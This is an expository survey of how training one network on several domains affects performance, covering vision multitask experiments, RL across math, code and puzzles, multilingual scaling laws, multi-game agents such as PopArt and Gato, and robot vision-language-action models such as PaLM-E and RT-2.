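A repeat of the experiment used a larger network, with 16.5 million parameters. Pairs of tasks did 13.5% better on average than half-size specialists, compared with 1.2% worse in the first experiment. Most of that change comes from a few very large gains, such as 89% for one task, so it isn't strong evidence that size removes interference. Each pair gives two results, one per task, and the number of improvements among the 20 results rose only from 11 to 12.

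The choice of tasks mattered at least as much as the number. In the small network, learning to label objects made edge detection 35% worse, while learning which way each surface faces made it 12% better. Across all the experiments, adding this surface task improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but results on the surface task itself tended to get worse. C(n) counts only the effect on tasks already in the network, so it leaves out this decline when the surface task is the one being added.

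Similarity between tasks did not reliably predict whether they would help one another. In a second set of five tasks, four similar ones about three-dimensional shape mostly helped one another, but in the first set, the two tasks about three-dimensional shape did slightly worse together than apart in the small network.

### Mathematics, code and puzzles together

Language models allow a test with domains that are further apart. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and in every combination. Scores in brackets are for domains the model did not train on.

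| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.5 | (64.2) | (22.4) | 45.1 |
| Code | (19.2) | 74.0 | (22.6) | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | (29.5) | (71.4) | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | (44.9) | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Puzzles and code | (32.1) | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | (25.3) | 48.9 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

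The model trained on all three domains has the highest overall average, 56.57 against 50.89 for the best two-domain model. But the two-domain model was trained on puzzles and code, with no mathematics, and three of the seven tests are in mathematics. Those three tests add 7.6 points to the three-domain model's lead, and the code and puzzle tests reduce it by 1.9. The higher average therefore shows that training on a subject improves results in that subject, not that the third domain helped the other two.

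Adding a second training domain lowers a model's score on the domain it already trained on by 2.5 points on average, and adding a third lowers its scores on the earlier two by an average of 0.9. Puzzles account for the whole loss. Adding mathematics lowered the puzzle score from 62.0 to 49.8, and adding code instead lowered it to 55.2, whereas mathematics and code scores usually rose a little with a second domain. Adding code as a third domain to mathematics and puzzles changed neither of their scores by more than 0.1 points.

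The models were probably trained on different amounts of data. Li and colleagues cut their largest datasets to 10,000 examples each, but they seem to have combined the datasets without reducing them further. If so, the three-domain model had about 40,000 examples, compared with 20,000 for mathematics alone and 8,000 for puzzles alone. Each domain kept all its examples, so a shortage of puzzles doesn't explain the drop in puzzle performance, but the models trained on several domains may have benefited from more training overall.

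Small differences in these scores mean little. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the mathematics average by 1.1 points. The drop in the puzzle score is much too large to explain this way.

### How much the order matters

Developers who train on one domain after another also have to choose an order. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order using RL on a 4-billion-parameter model, with 5,000 examples each of mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points the score on the first domain changed after the model trained on a second.

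| First domain | Then mathematics | Then science | Then logic | Then puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | +0.5 | −0.6 | −4.0 |
| Science | −12.9 | – | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Logic | −2.1 | −5.1 | – | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.3 | – |

Mathematics training lowered the science score by 12.9 points, but science training did not lower the mathematics score. A model that learned mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. A model that learned them in the reverse order scored lower on both, at 77.8% and 25.4%. A single number therefore can't describe how compatible two domains are, because compatibility depends on which one the model learns first.

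Yang and colleagues then trained on three domains in all six possible orders, and also on all three mixed together.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6% | 35.9% | 83.0% | 67.1% |
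| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8% | 38.0% | 75.9% | 65.6% |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0% | 29.3% | 81.7% | 62.7% |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0% | 30.4% | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |

With the same model and examples, the best order of domains matched the specialists on average, and the worst fell 13 points short. Mixing the domains beat every order on average, though the mathematics score fell by 2.3 points. When puzzles replaced logic, mixing was again slightly better than three specialists on average (47.7% against 47.1%), and the mathematics score again fell slightly.

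The gain in logic from mixing is less certain than it looks. A model trained on logic alone reached 97.7% in scores that Yang and colleagues logged during training, which is higher than both the 88.1% and the 95.4% in the final comparison. The difference may therefore depend on how they ran the test. The mixed model also trained on three times as many examples in total, although it had no more from each domain than that domain's specialist did.

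In these tables, averaged over the six orders, the second stage lowered the earlier domain's score by 3.5 points, and the third lowered the two earlier domains' scores by 2.1 points each. With puzzles in place of logic, the drops were 3.1 and 1.4 points. The harm that mathematics does to science strongly affects these averages, but without it the drops in the set with logic are still 1.6 points for the second stage and 0.9 for the third. The third stage may do less harm partly because a domain can lose the same ability only once. When logic followed science and mathematics, science had already fallen to 25.4%, and it recovered slightly.

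The newly added domain, however, fell short of its specialist by an average of 1.8 points when it came second and 8.5 points when it came third. If the effects of the two earlier domains added up, the shortfall in third place would be 3.5 points. Most of the excess comes from logic, which reached only 63.8% after science and mathematics. The model must have learned logic badly rather than forgotten it, because logic came last in that order. Cai and colleagues found that mathematics training similarly hampered the learning of chat, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same here. When puzzles replaced logic, the shortfall grew only from 0.8 points in second place to 1.4 in third.

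This is the study's best support for the progressive claim, and it concerns the new domain rather than the old ones. It comes from one small model, and Yang and colleagues gave each stage a fixed number of passes through the data, so a domain that was slow to learn in third place may have needed more time.

Mathematics also benefited from training on other subjects. RL on any one of the four domains raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 18 to 26 points, whereas the logic score rose by 77 points after logic training and by at most 13 after training on any other domain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so practice at any kind of reasoning helped it use what it had already learned. If so, how hard a domain is to add depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

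### Four domains, one after another

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, training on question answering and creative writing made a model worse at mathematics. The experiment also covers a fourth domain, and the table gives the scores after each stage.

| Test | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After creative writing | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
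| Mathematics | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 66.8 |
| Question answering | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.2 |

Code lost 2.0 points in the second stage. The two earlier domains lost an average of 3.1 points in the third stage, and the three earlier ones lost an average of 0.9 in the fourth. The loss rises and then falls, but these figures come from only one order of domains, so they mainly reflect which domain came when. Question answering came third, and adding it lowered mathematics by 6.6 points while code improved slightly. In a separate run in which mathematics came after question answering, question answering lost only 0.3 points.

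The conflict between mathematics and question answering varied with depth in the 36-layer network. In units that training on each subject had strongly changed, the two sets of changes tended to oppose each other in layers 3 to 6 and to agree in layers 14 to 21. The changes from code and mathematics agreed on average at every depth, which fits the finding that training on code alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6.

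The short extra round of mathematics training that repaired nearly all of the damage took 135 steps. A similar round of 150 steps on all four domains brought the mathematics score back only to 63.5, so training on mathematics alone worked better.

In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, the model learned each added domain almost as well as a specialist did, unlike the third domain in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. At the end of each domain's training stage, the model scored 0.3 points below the specialist in mathematics, 1.0 below in question answering, and 0.3 above in creative writing. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues continued each stage until the model stopped improving.

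Some of the newcomers also learned faster.

| Domain | Steps when trained alone | Steps in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 600 | 600 |
| Mathematics | 525 | 180 |
| Question answering | 705 | 300 |
| Creative writing | 120 | 135 |
| Total | 1,950 | 1,215 |

With the extra round of mathematics, the sequence took 1,350 steps and produced one model that averaged 0.9 points below the four specialists. Training on all four domains together took 1,035 steps and produced a model that averaged 1.6 points below them. On these figures, the second and third domains took less work to add than to train alone, which counts against the effort version of the claim. The step counts are imprecise because they depend on which saved version of the model did best on 30 to 50 validation questions. The saving also depends on the earlier domain, since mathematics took 675 steps after question answering, more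 than it took alone.

Thrun (1995) asked almost the opposite question in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* In object recognition tests, learners that could draw on earlier tasks were more accurate with less training data.

Ding and colleagues also trained Phi-4-mini, a model from another family, on mathematics and then question answering. Its mathematics score fell by 0.6 points, less than a tenth of the first model's loss. With only one run of each model, a drop this small could be chance. The severe damage may be specific to the first model or to its longer sequence of stages.

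### The marginal costs side by side

The next table shows how adding a domain affected performance on earlier ones. Positive numbers mean performance got worse. They are in percentage points of test score, except for the vision tasks, where they are percentages of the specialists' loss. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
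| Video inputs, plain joint training (Wang and colleagues) | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.4 | – | – |
| Vision tasks, small network (Standley and colleagues) | 7.6 | −0.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Mathematics, code, puzzles, mixed RL (Li and colleagues) | 2.5 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Mathematics, science, logic, sequential RL (Yang and colleagues) | 3.5 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Mathematics, science, puzzles, sequential RL (Yang and colleagues) | 3.1 | 1.4 | – | – |
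| Code, mathematics, question answering, writing, sequential RL (Ding and colleagues) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | – |

In all four rows that average over every order or combination, the third domain costs less than the second. It costs clearly more only in the last row, which is weaker evidence because it uses a single order. The experiments are small, mostly with one training run per combination. Among the rows that don't depend on a single order, only the vision row goes beyond three domains, and there the cost rises again. Three domains may be too few to use up the capacity of a language model with billions of parameters, so the cost could still rise as more are added.

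### Do pairs predict groups of three?

If results for pairs of domains predicted results for larger groups, developers could estimate the effect of adding a tenth domain without training every combination of ten. Standley and colleagues predicted a task's loss in a larger network by averaging its losses when paired with each of the other tasks. For example, if task A has a loss of 0.1 when it shares a network with B and 0.6 when it shares one with C, its predicted loss in a network for all three is 0.35.

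If this rule holds exactly, moving from two tasks to three causes no additional harm on average, because the increase for one pair cancels the decrease for the other. C(3) is then zero, but it would equal C(2) if the harms from B and C added up.

The results of Li and colleagues lie between averaging and adding.

| Domain | Predicted by averaging the pairs | Predicted by adding the pair effects | Actual score with three domains |
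|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.5 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| Code | 75.0 | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| Puzzles | 52.5 | 43.0 | 49.7 |

Averaging predicts the result to within 3 points for every domain. Adding is slightly more accurate for mathematics but greatly overestimates the loss for puzzles. Mathematics and code seem to damage puzzle-solving in overlapping ways, so whichever is added second does less further damage.

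In the small vision network, averaging works well overall for three tasks but becomes inaccurate with more. It predicts that the average loss against full-size specialists will stay near 7.6% however many tasks are included, but the loss reached 19.0% with five. The fifth task did more harm than even adding would predict. A rule can therefore help choose which tasks to combine and still predict the total loss poorly.

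Training on three domains in sequence can cause losses that don't appear with any two of them. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, adding up the pair effects predicts the mathematics score to within about a point in all six orders of mathematics, science and logic. For logic after science and mathematics, the same method predicts about 80%, but the actual score was 63.8%. Logic lost 24 points in total, although science alone had lowered it by 7.6 points and mathematics alone by 0.3.

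Later researchers have mostly used prediction to save computing time. *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) estimated, from a single training run, how a training step for one task affects the others. Choosing groups for the five vision tasks this way took 100 to 137 hours, compared with 778 for the rule based on pairs and 1,696 for training every combination. The pair rule did better when the budget allowed more networks, because the groups could then be pairs with measured results instead of larger groups with estimated ones.

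Grouping tasks well can avoid most of the increase in loss from sharing one network. In *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021), one network for five vision tasks had a total loss of 0.594, while five separate networks had 0.535. Two networks, with the tasks divided between them by the pair rule, had 0.540. These results are from single runs, since each run took about 146 hours of processor time.

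*Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* found that averages of pair results are not always enough to predict how larger groups of tasks will do. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) also scores tasks by how they do together in larger groups, to capture more of their interactions. Even predicting pair results quickly is still a research problem. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reduced the time needed on a dataset of face photographs from 6.9 hours to 2.5.

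Pair results may not carry over to another network, either. Standley and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the pair results from their small and large networks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Developers who measured every pair on the small network would have learned almost nothing about which tasks to combine in the large one.

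## What happens with a hundred languages or dozens of games?

With only three or four domains, one unusual domain can decide the result, but there are enough languages and video games to show a trend. Researchers have trained single networks on more than 400 languages, and others on more than 1,000 games. They have also varied the number of languages step by step.

### The curse of multilinguality

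*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) trained language models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every set included the same seven, among them English, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. It then tested whether each model could tell if one sentence follows from another.

Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially for languages with little text, which benefited from similar languages with more. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100, a loss of about 0.04 percentage points per added language. Conneau and colleagues called this decline the curse of multilinguality. The effect of adding languages did worsen in this experiment, from a gain at first to a loss later.

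Much of the decline came from a shortage of capacity. When the researchers widened the network as they added languages, a model with 30 languages did as well as one with 7. A still wider model with 100 languages lagged behind, which they attribute to the fixed vocabulary of 150,000 word pieces shared by all the languages. In another test with 100 languages, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces raised accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the rest of the network shrank to keep the total number of parameters the same. Their final model, with 550 million parameters and much more training text, covered 100 languages and was still competitive with strong English-only models on English tests.

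### Which languages help each other

A much larger study came six years later. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To find out which languages help each other, they compared a model trained on one language with a model of the same size that split its training equally between that language and another. Their transfer score is

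(2d − b)/d,

where d is the number of tokens the one-language model has read and b is the total number the two-language model needs to reach the same loss. Only half of b is in the language they are testing, so b equals 2d, and the score is zero, if the other language makes no difference. They set d at 42 billion. A two-language model that caught up after 63 billion tokens would score 0.5, and one that took 105 billion would score −0.5.

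They measured this score directly for about 80 language pairs and estimated it for the remaining pairs among 38 languages. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main chart, and French for 16. Close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, so even languages with a common script typically interfered with each other a little. Similarity predicted which pairings would help more reliably here than in the vision experiments by Standley and colleagues, where similar tasks did not reliably help each other.

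Help between languages is often one-sided. French and Spanish benefit each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much one language helps another barely predicts how much it gets in return (the correlation is −0.11). In larger models, the scores of interfering pairs moved closer to zero, and those of helpful pairs rose modestly.

### The price of doubling the languages

Longpre and colleagues then trained models on sets of 4 to 50 languages, with the same amount of text from each, and fitted the loss on one language with

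L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β.

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens in the test language, and L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last is the loss due to limited data. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Adding languages therefore increases the capacity term, because more languages have to share the same parameters. It also reduces the data term, because text in one language partly substitutes for text in another.

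If N and D stay fixed, the second language raises the capacity term by 7.9% of its one-language value, the third by another 4.9%, and the tenth by only 1.5%. The total harm keeps growing, but each language adds less than the one before, which is the opposite of the progressive claim. The formula did not guarantee this result, since a φ above 1 would have made each language more harmful than the last.

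The same formula can also produce the pattern that Conneau and colleagues found. A language with little text has a large data term. If this term is four times the capacity term in a one-language model, adding languages lowers that language's loss until the model has about 12 languages, then raises it. The change in loss from each added language therefore does rise, from below zero to slightly above it.

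Developers who want to add languages can avoid the loss by training a larger model on more text. To multiply the number of languages by r without making any of them worse, the cheapest plan is to multiply

- model size by r^(φ/α),
- total training data by r^(1 + ψ/β),
- and therefore computing power by r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β), which the fit puts at r^0.97.

Longpre and colleagues calculate that quadrupling the number of languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data. By the same exponents, doubling the number requires a model 1.18 times as large, 1.66 times as much data and 1.96 times as much computing power. Each language then has 17% less text of its own, and what the model learns from the other languages makes up the difference. The next table starts with a five-language model and doubles the number of languages three times. Its last column compares the computing power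 for each newly added language with the average for the original five.

| Languages | Model size | Total data | Computing power | Computing power per added language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.66 | 1.96 | 96% |
| 20 | 1.40 | 2.74 | 3.84 | 94% |
| 40 | 1.66 | 4.54 | 7.52 | 92% |

Each added language needs slightly fewer resources than the last, but the decline is so small that it is safer to call the requirement constant. Changing ψ from −0.04 to about −0.036 would bring the exponent to exactly 1, which would mean that every language needs the same amount. A sharply rising requirement would be hard to reconcile with these data, especially since the larger sets contained rarer and more distant languages, such as Bambara and Samoan, which should have made the later additions look harder.

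Training one model for many languages instead of separate models also saves little computing power but a lot of storage. By the formula, one model for 40 languages takes about 36 times as much computing power to train as a model for one language, while 40 separate models take 40 times as much. But the combined model is only about two and a half times as large as a model for one language.

These figures measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to how well it reasons or follows instructions in each language. They also assume that every language has enough text. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi has less than 1% as much text as English, and Swahili has 0.03%. Developers can't easily multiply the data for such languages, and repeating the same text helps less each time.

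Even someone who needs a model for only one language may benefit from training on others. In models with 2 billion parameters, training a finished multilingual model further on one language gave better results than starting from scratch when the budget was below about 144 billion tokens. Above 283 billion tokens, starting from scratch was better for every language tested.

### Why one network failed at many games

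DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, like AlphaZero, used one general method but trained a separate network for each game. When researchers later trained one network on many Atari games together, it did much worse than networks trained on a single game each.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) traced much of the problem to differences in how games are scored. In reinforcement learning, the size of a parameter change depends on the size of the return, which is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less. The average return their system tracked rose above 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never above 15 in *Bowling*. A network that learns both games will change its parameters mostly to suit *Crazy Climber*.

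The usual remedy was to clip rewards to between −1 and 1. This changes the aim of the game, because a small prize can then count as much as a large one. Returns also still differ in scale between games that give rewards often and games that give them rarely. Developers can't work out the right scale for each game in advance, because returns grow as the network gets better at playing.

PopArt keeps a running average μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game, and trains the network on (G − μ)/σ instead of the return G. Suppose returns average 2,000 in one game, with a standard deviation of 500, and 10 in another, with a standard deviation of 2. A return one standard deviation above average is 500 points above it in the first game and 2 points above it in the second, but both become 1 after the adjustment.

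The adjustment creates a new problem, because μ and σ keep changing during training. If μ is 10, σ is 2 and the network's adjusted prediction is 1, the predicted return is 12. If μ then moves to 11 and σ to 4, the same output would give a predicted return of 15, although the network has learned nothing that justifies the change. PopArt therefore rescales the last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes 0.25 and the predicted return stays at 12.

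Hessel and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games with a single network that had to identify each game from the screen. The table gives the network's median score across the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| Training | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards and no PopArt, the network learned nothing in at least half of the games. PopArt also gives each game its own output for predicting returns, which adds some capacity, so the researchers tested those outputs without the rescaling. That network did slightly worse than one with neither, so the improvement came from the rescaling. Most of the apparent difficulty of playing 57 games with one network had come from a few games dominating training.

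### Learning from recorded play

Another way to put games on the same scale is to have a network imitate recordings. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on recordings of 41 Atari games, made by game-playing programs at every stage from beginner to expert. The network learned to predict the next return, action and reward from the recent screens, much as a language model predicts the next word. Imitating beginners would produce poor play, so when the network played, it first picked a return that was high but plausible, and then an action likely to lead to it.

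With 200 million parameters, the network reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of its game scores. The recordings it learned from averaged 101%, so it played better than most of them. The best single-game specialists did better still, but they used other training methods and network designs, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a network.

Lee and colleagues also trained versions with 10 million and 40 million parameters, and scores rose reliably with size. This improvement depended on the training method. A form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, did not improve with size on the same games, and its larger networks did much worse when the researchers adapted them to new games.

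Training on earlier games made new ones easier to learn. Lee and colleagues held back five games and gave each network only 1% of the usual recordings of them. Networks that had already learned the other 41 games did better than a network trained from scratch, and larger decision transformers gained more.

In the same month, DeepMind published a more varied experiment. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, navigation in 3D worlds, conversation, image captions and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It converted every input and output into one sequence of tokens. On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato scored over half as much as the expert it had imitated.

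Reed and colleagues also trained a specialist of the same size as Gato, 1.18 billion parameters, on 51 Atari games only. It beat the average human on 44 of them, whereas Gato did so on 23. This is one of the clearest cases of breadth reducing performance. Those games made up only 9.5% of Gato's training examples, but by the paper's figures that was enough to go through the Atari recordings about 40 times. A shortage of capacity is therefore a more plausible explanation than too little practice. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better. Across versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, average performance rose with size for the same amount of training.

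Gato's broad training did not always help with a new task. On the Atari game *Boxing*, which Reed and colleagues had left out of the training, a network trained from scratch did better than any trained on other tasks first. They suspect the game looks too different from the rest of the training data. But when the new task was balancing a simulated pole on a cart, training on the full mix of tasks gave a better start than training only on similar ones. Two years later, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) still described transfer between domains in such agents as a possibility that no known work had demonstrated.

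### Game agents built on language models

Newer game agents usually start from a model that already understands text and images. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent of the same name, a small Gemini model trained further on seven commercial video games and three research environments. The agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. Its developers found they had to mix Gemini's original kind of training data with the gameplay to preserve its abilities in conversation, reasoning and vision. This is the same replay method used to prevent forgetting.

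SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources than at handling objects. Its developers also tested it on two games kept out of training, *Minecraft* and the Viking survival game *ASKA*, and report that its skills carried over. All its gameplay training was in English, but it could also follow instructions in French, German and Chinese, so its developers did not have to teach it each game again in those languages.

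Others have increased the number of games. *Game-TARS* (2025) uses the same keyboard and mouse actions for every game, which let its developers pool more than 20,000 hours of play in one format. *NitroGen* (2026) reports training on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games outside its training data, the model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. That figure is the best case, not an average, but it is consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues.

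Clearer examples may matter more than additional hours of play. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), an AI coding agent built new games along with scripted players that could read each game's hidden state, such as the exact position of a target. A model trained on 150 hours of this scripted play did better on public tests than models trained on thousands of hours of human play. If this result holds more widely, adding a game could take much less work, because the expensive part has been recording people playing.

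A general model may not need any training on a game. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four general-purpose coding agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in *Minecraft*. The agents divided up the work, wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, and won after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They played on Easy difficulty, and a software library let their programs control the characters directly, so they did not have to play from the screen. Almost all the work of adding this game happened while the agents were playing, and it could not have damaged their other abilities because nobody changed their parameters.

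### The two curves compared

The measured trend for languages is encouraging for anyone building a general system. At a fixed model size, each new language usually does less harm to performance than the one before, and the computing power needed to prevent the harm grows almost in proportion to the number of languages. The Atari studies compare dozens of games with one and skip the numbers in between, so they show that sharing a network can hurt performance, but not whether the fortieth game does more harm than the fourth.

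A larger model helps in both cases, though the evidence is stronger for languages. Longpre et al. compared each multilingual model with a one-language model of the same size, and the performance gap shrank as both grew. Lee et al. and Reed et al. found that larger networks play many games better, but they didn't also enlarge the single-game specialists. Larger specialists might have improved just as much, leaving the gap between generalists and specialists unchanged.

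Making the model larger also helps only if the training method treats the domains evenly. This is easier with languages, because predicting the next token produces errors of roughly similar size in French and in Hindi. Errors in Atari games varied much more until researchers rescaled the returns or switched to imitation. Giving the early 57-game network more parameters would probably have done little for *Bowling* while *Crazy Climber* still dominated every update.

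## What happens when physical action is added to vision and language?

A robot that follows instructions needs language to understand a request, vision to see the room, and action to carry the request out. Developers have mostly added these in that order, by taking a network that already handles text and images and teaching it to move a robot. The result is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. This order makes action a natural third domain for testing the claim that each new domain is harder to add than the last, but action also differs from text and images in ways unrelated to the order.

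### Scarce data, fast commands and growing errors

The web holds vast amounts of text and captioned pictures but almost no records of the motor commands behind a movement, so people have to produce them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a robot test says that someone usually operates the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, while *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled a little over a million robot recordings from 21 institutions, covering 22 kinds of robot.

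Motor commands also differ from text in that they consist of continuous quantities, such as how far to move a robot's hand in each direction, whereas a language model picks each token from a fixed list. Commands must also arrive on time. A chatbot can take ten seconds to answer, but if a robot pouring coffee needs that long to notice that the cup is full, the cup will overflow. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, operating a robot safely requires a response in less than a second.

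The third difficulty is that errors compound, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. Suppose a robot has learned only from recordings of successful work and has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step. After a slip it faces scenes that the recordings never showed, so assume that it handles every later step badly too. In a task of 200 steps, it will then handle about 19 steps badly on average, compared with 0.2 if slips didn't affect later steps. For a small error rate ε and T steps, the expected number of bad steps is roughly εT²/2, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples that number. Real robots do better than this when their training data include recoveries from mistakes.

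All three difficulties would exist for a network that did nothing except control a robot.

### What PaLM-E lost

The most quoted evidence that robot training damages language comes from *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which joined Google's language model PaLM to an image encoder and trained the whole network on web images and robot data together. PaLM-E learned to write plans for robots as text, but not to control their motors. Separate programs for short movements can then carry out the plans, as the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) explains.

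The table shows how the language scores of three sizes of PaLM-E differed from those of the PaLM models they were built from. Generation tasks include recalling the answer to a trivia question, and understanding tasks include choosing the best ending for a story.

| Parameters | Language generation | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | −87.3% | −15.0% |
| 84 billion | −61.6% | −4.3% |
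| 562 billion | −3.9% | +0.4% |

The smallest model lost most of its ability to generate language, while the largest lost very little. Robot data may not have caused much of this loss, even though the result looks like a strong case of interference that disappears in larger models. Only 8.9% of the training mixture was robot data. About 0.5% was plain text, and nearly all the rest was pictures with captions or questions. The small model may have forgotten language mainly because it was trained on so little plain text. Khandelwal and colleagues saw similar forgetting even with a much larger share of text.

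Driess and colleagues also trained versions with a frozen language model, which kept its language ability but sometimes struggled with robot tasks.

Training on the full mixture helped the robots. In a planning test with only 320 examples per task, adding pictures and other robots' data roughly doubled the success rate compared with training on that robot's data alone. The 12-billion-parameter model also got much worse at language, and C(n) would count that loss but not the gain in planning.

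### Writing movements as tokens

Google DeepMind next had the network produce the motor commands itself. *RT-2* (2023) describes a model of the same name that writes each command as eight whole numbers. One indicates whether to stop, three give the hand's movement, three give its rotation, and the last sets the gripper. The developers divided the allowed range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal steps. If a hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way, each step covers about 0.4 millimetres, and a movement of 2 centimetres forward becomes the number 179.

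Each number is a token, so the network can learn to predict it exactly as it predicts the next word. When the robot is running, the software allows only tokens that form a valid command. Text and movement share one kind of loss, which removes one source of interference, the mismatch in scale that let *Crazy Climber* dominate a network playing many Atari games. Using tokens also avoids adding a new output module that would have to be trained from scratch.

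But using the same tokens doesn't stop a network from forgetting, so RT-2's developers kept web images and text in the training data alongside the robot recordings, a form of replay. They tested this against other ways of training on tasks with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were new to the robot.

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, from scratch | 9% | – |
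| Web data first, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Web data first, then both together | 44% | 63% |

Most of the benefit came from training on text and images first. Replay added only 2 points in the smaller model but 11 in the larger one.

Comparing with the 9% figure exaggerates the gain from the other domains, because a network with 5 billion parameters is far too large for the amount of robot data. RT-1, an earlier robot controller with about 35 million parameters, some pretrained on images, scored 32% on the same kind of test. On tasks both had been trained on, RT-1 and RT-2 each succeeded about 90% of the time. Knowledge from the web therefore helped mainly in unfamiliar situations.

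RT-2 could work out which object an instruction meant, even when that took some reasoning, but its physical skills were still limited to those in the recordings. It was also slow, with the largest version issuing one to three commands per second and the smaller one about five.

### Do other robots' data help?

A command that closes one robot's gripper may not work on another robot, even one built for the same purpose. *Open X-Embodiment* tested whether one network can nevertheless learn from recordings of several robots. It converted the data from nine robot arms into a common format, with a picture and an instruction as input and a short list of numbers as output. It did not align the directions of movement, so the same numbers could move two robots differently.

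Laboratories with little data of their own gained the most. In four of five cases, RT-1-X, the small RT-1 network trained on the pooled data, beat the method the laboratory had developed for its own robot. Its average success rate was 50% higher than that of the laboratories' methods, in relative terms.

The results were different for robots that already had plenty of data. The next table compares RT-1 trained on one robot's data with RT-1-X and with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter network trained on the pooled data.

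| Test | RT-1, one robot's data | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge tasks at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1 and RT-1-X are the same size, so comparing the first two columns is a fair test of interference. Training on pooled data made the small network worse in each comparison. This resembles the curse of multilinguality that Conneau and colleagues found. The last column shows that a much larger network can avoid the loss, but size may not be the only reason, since RT-2-X was also trained on web data.

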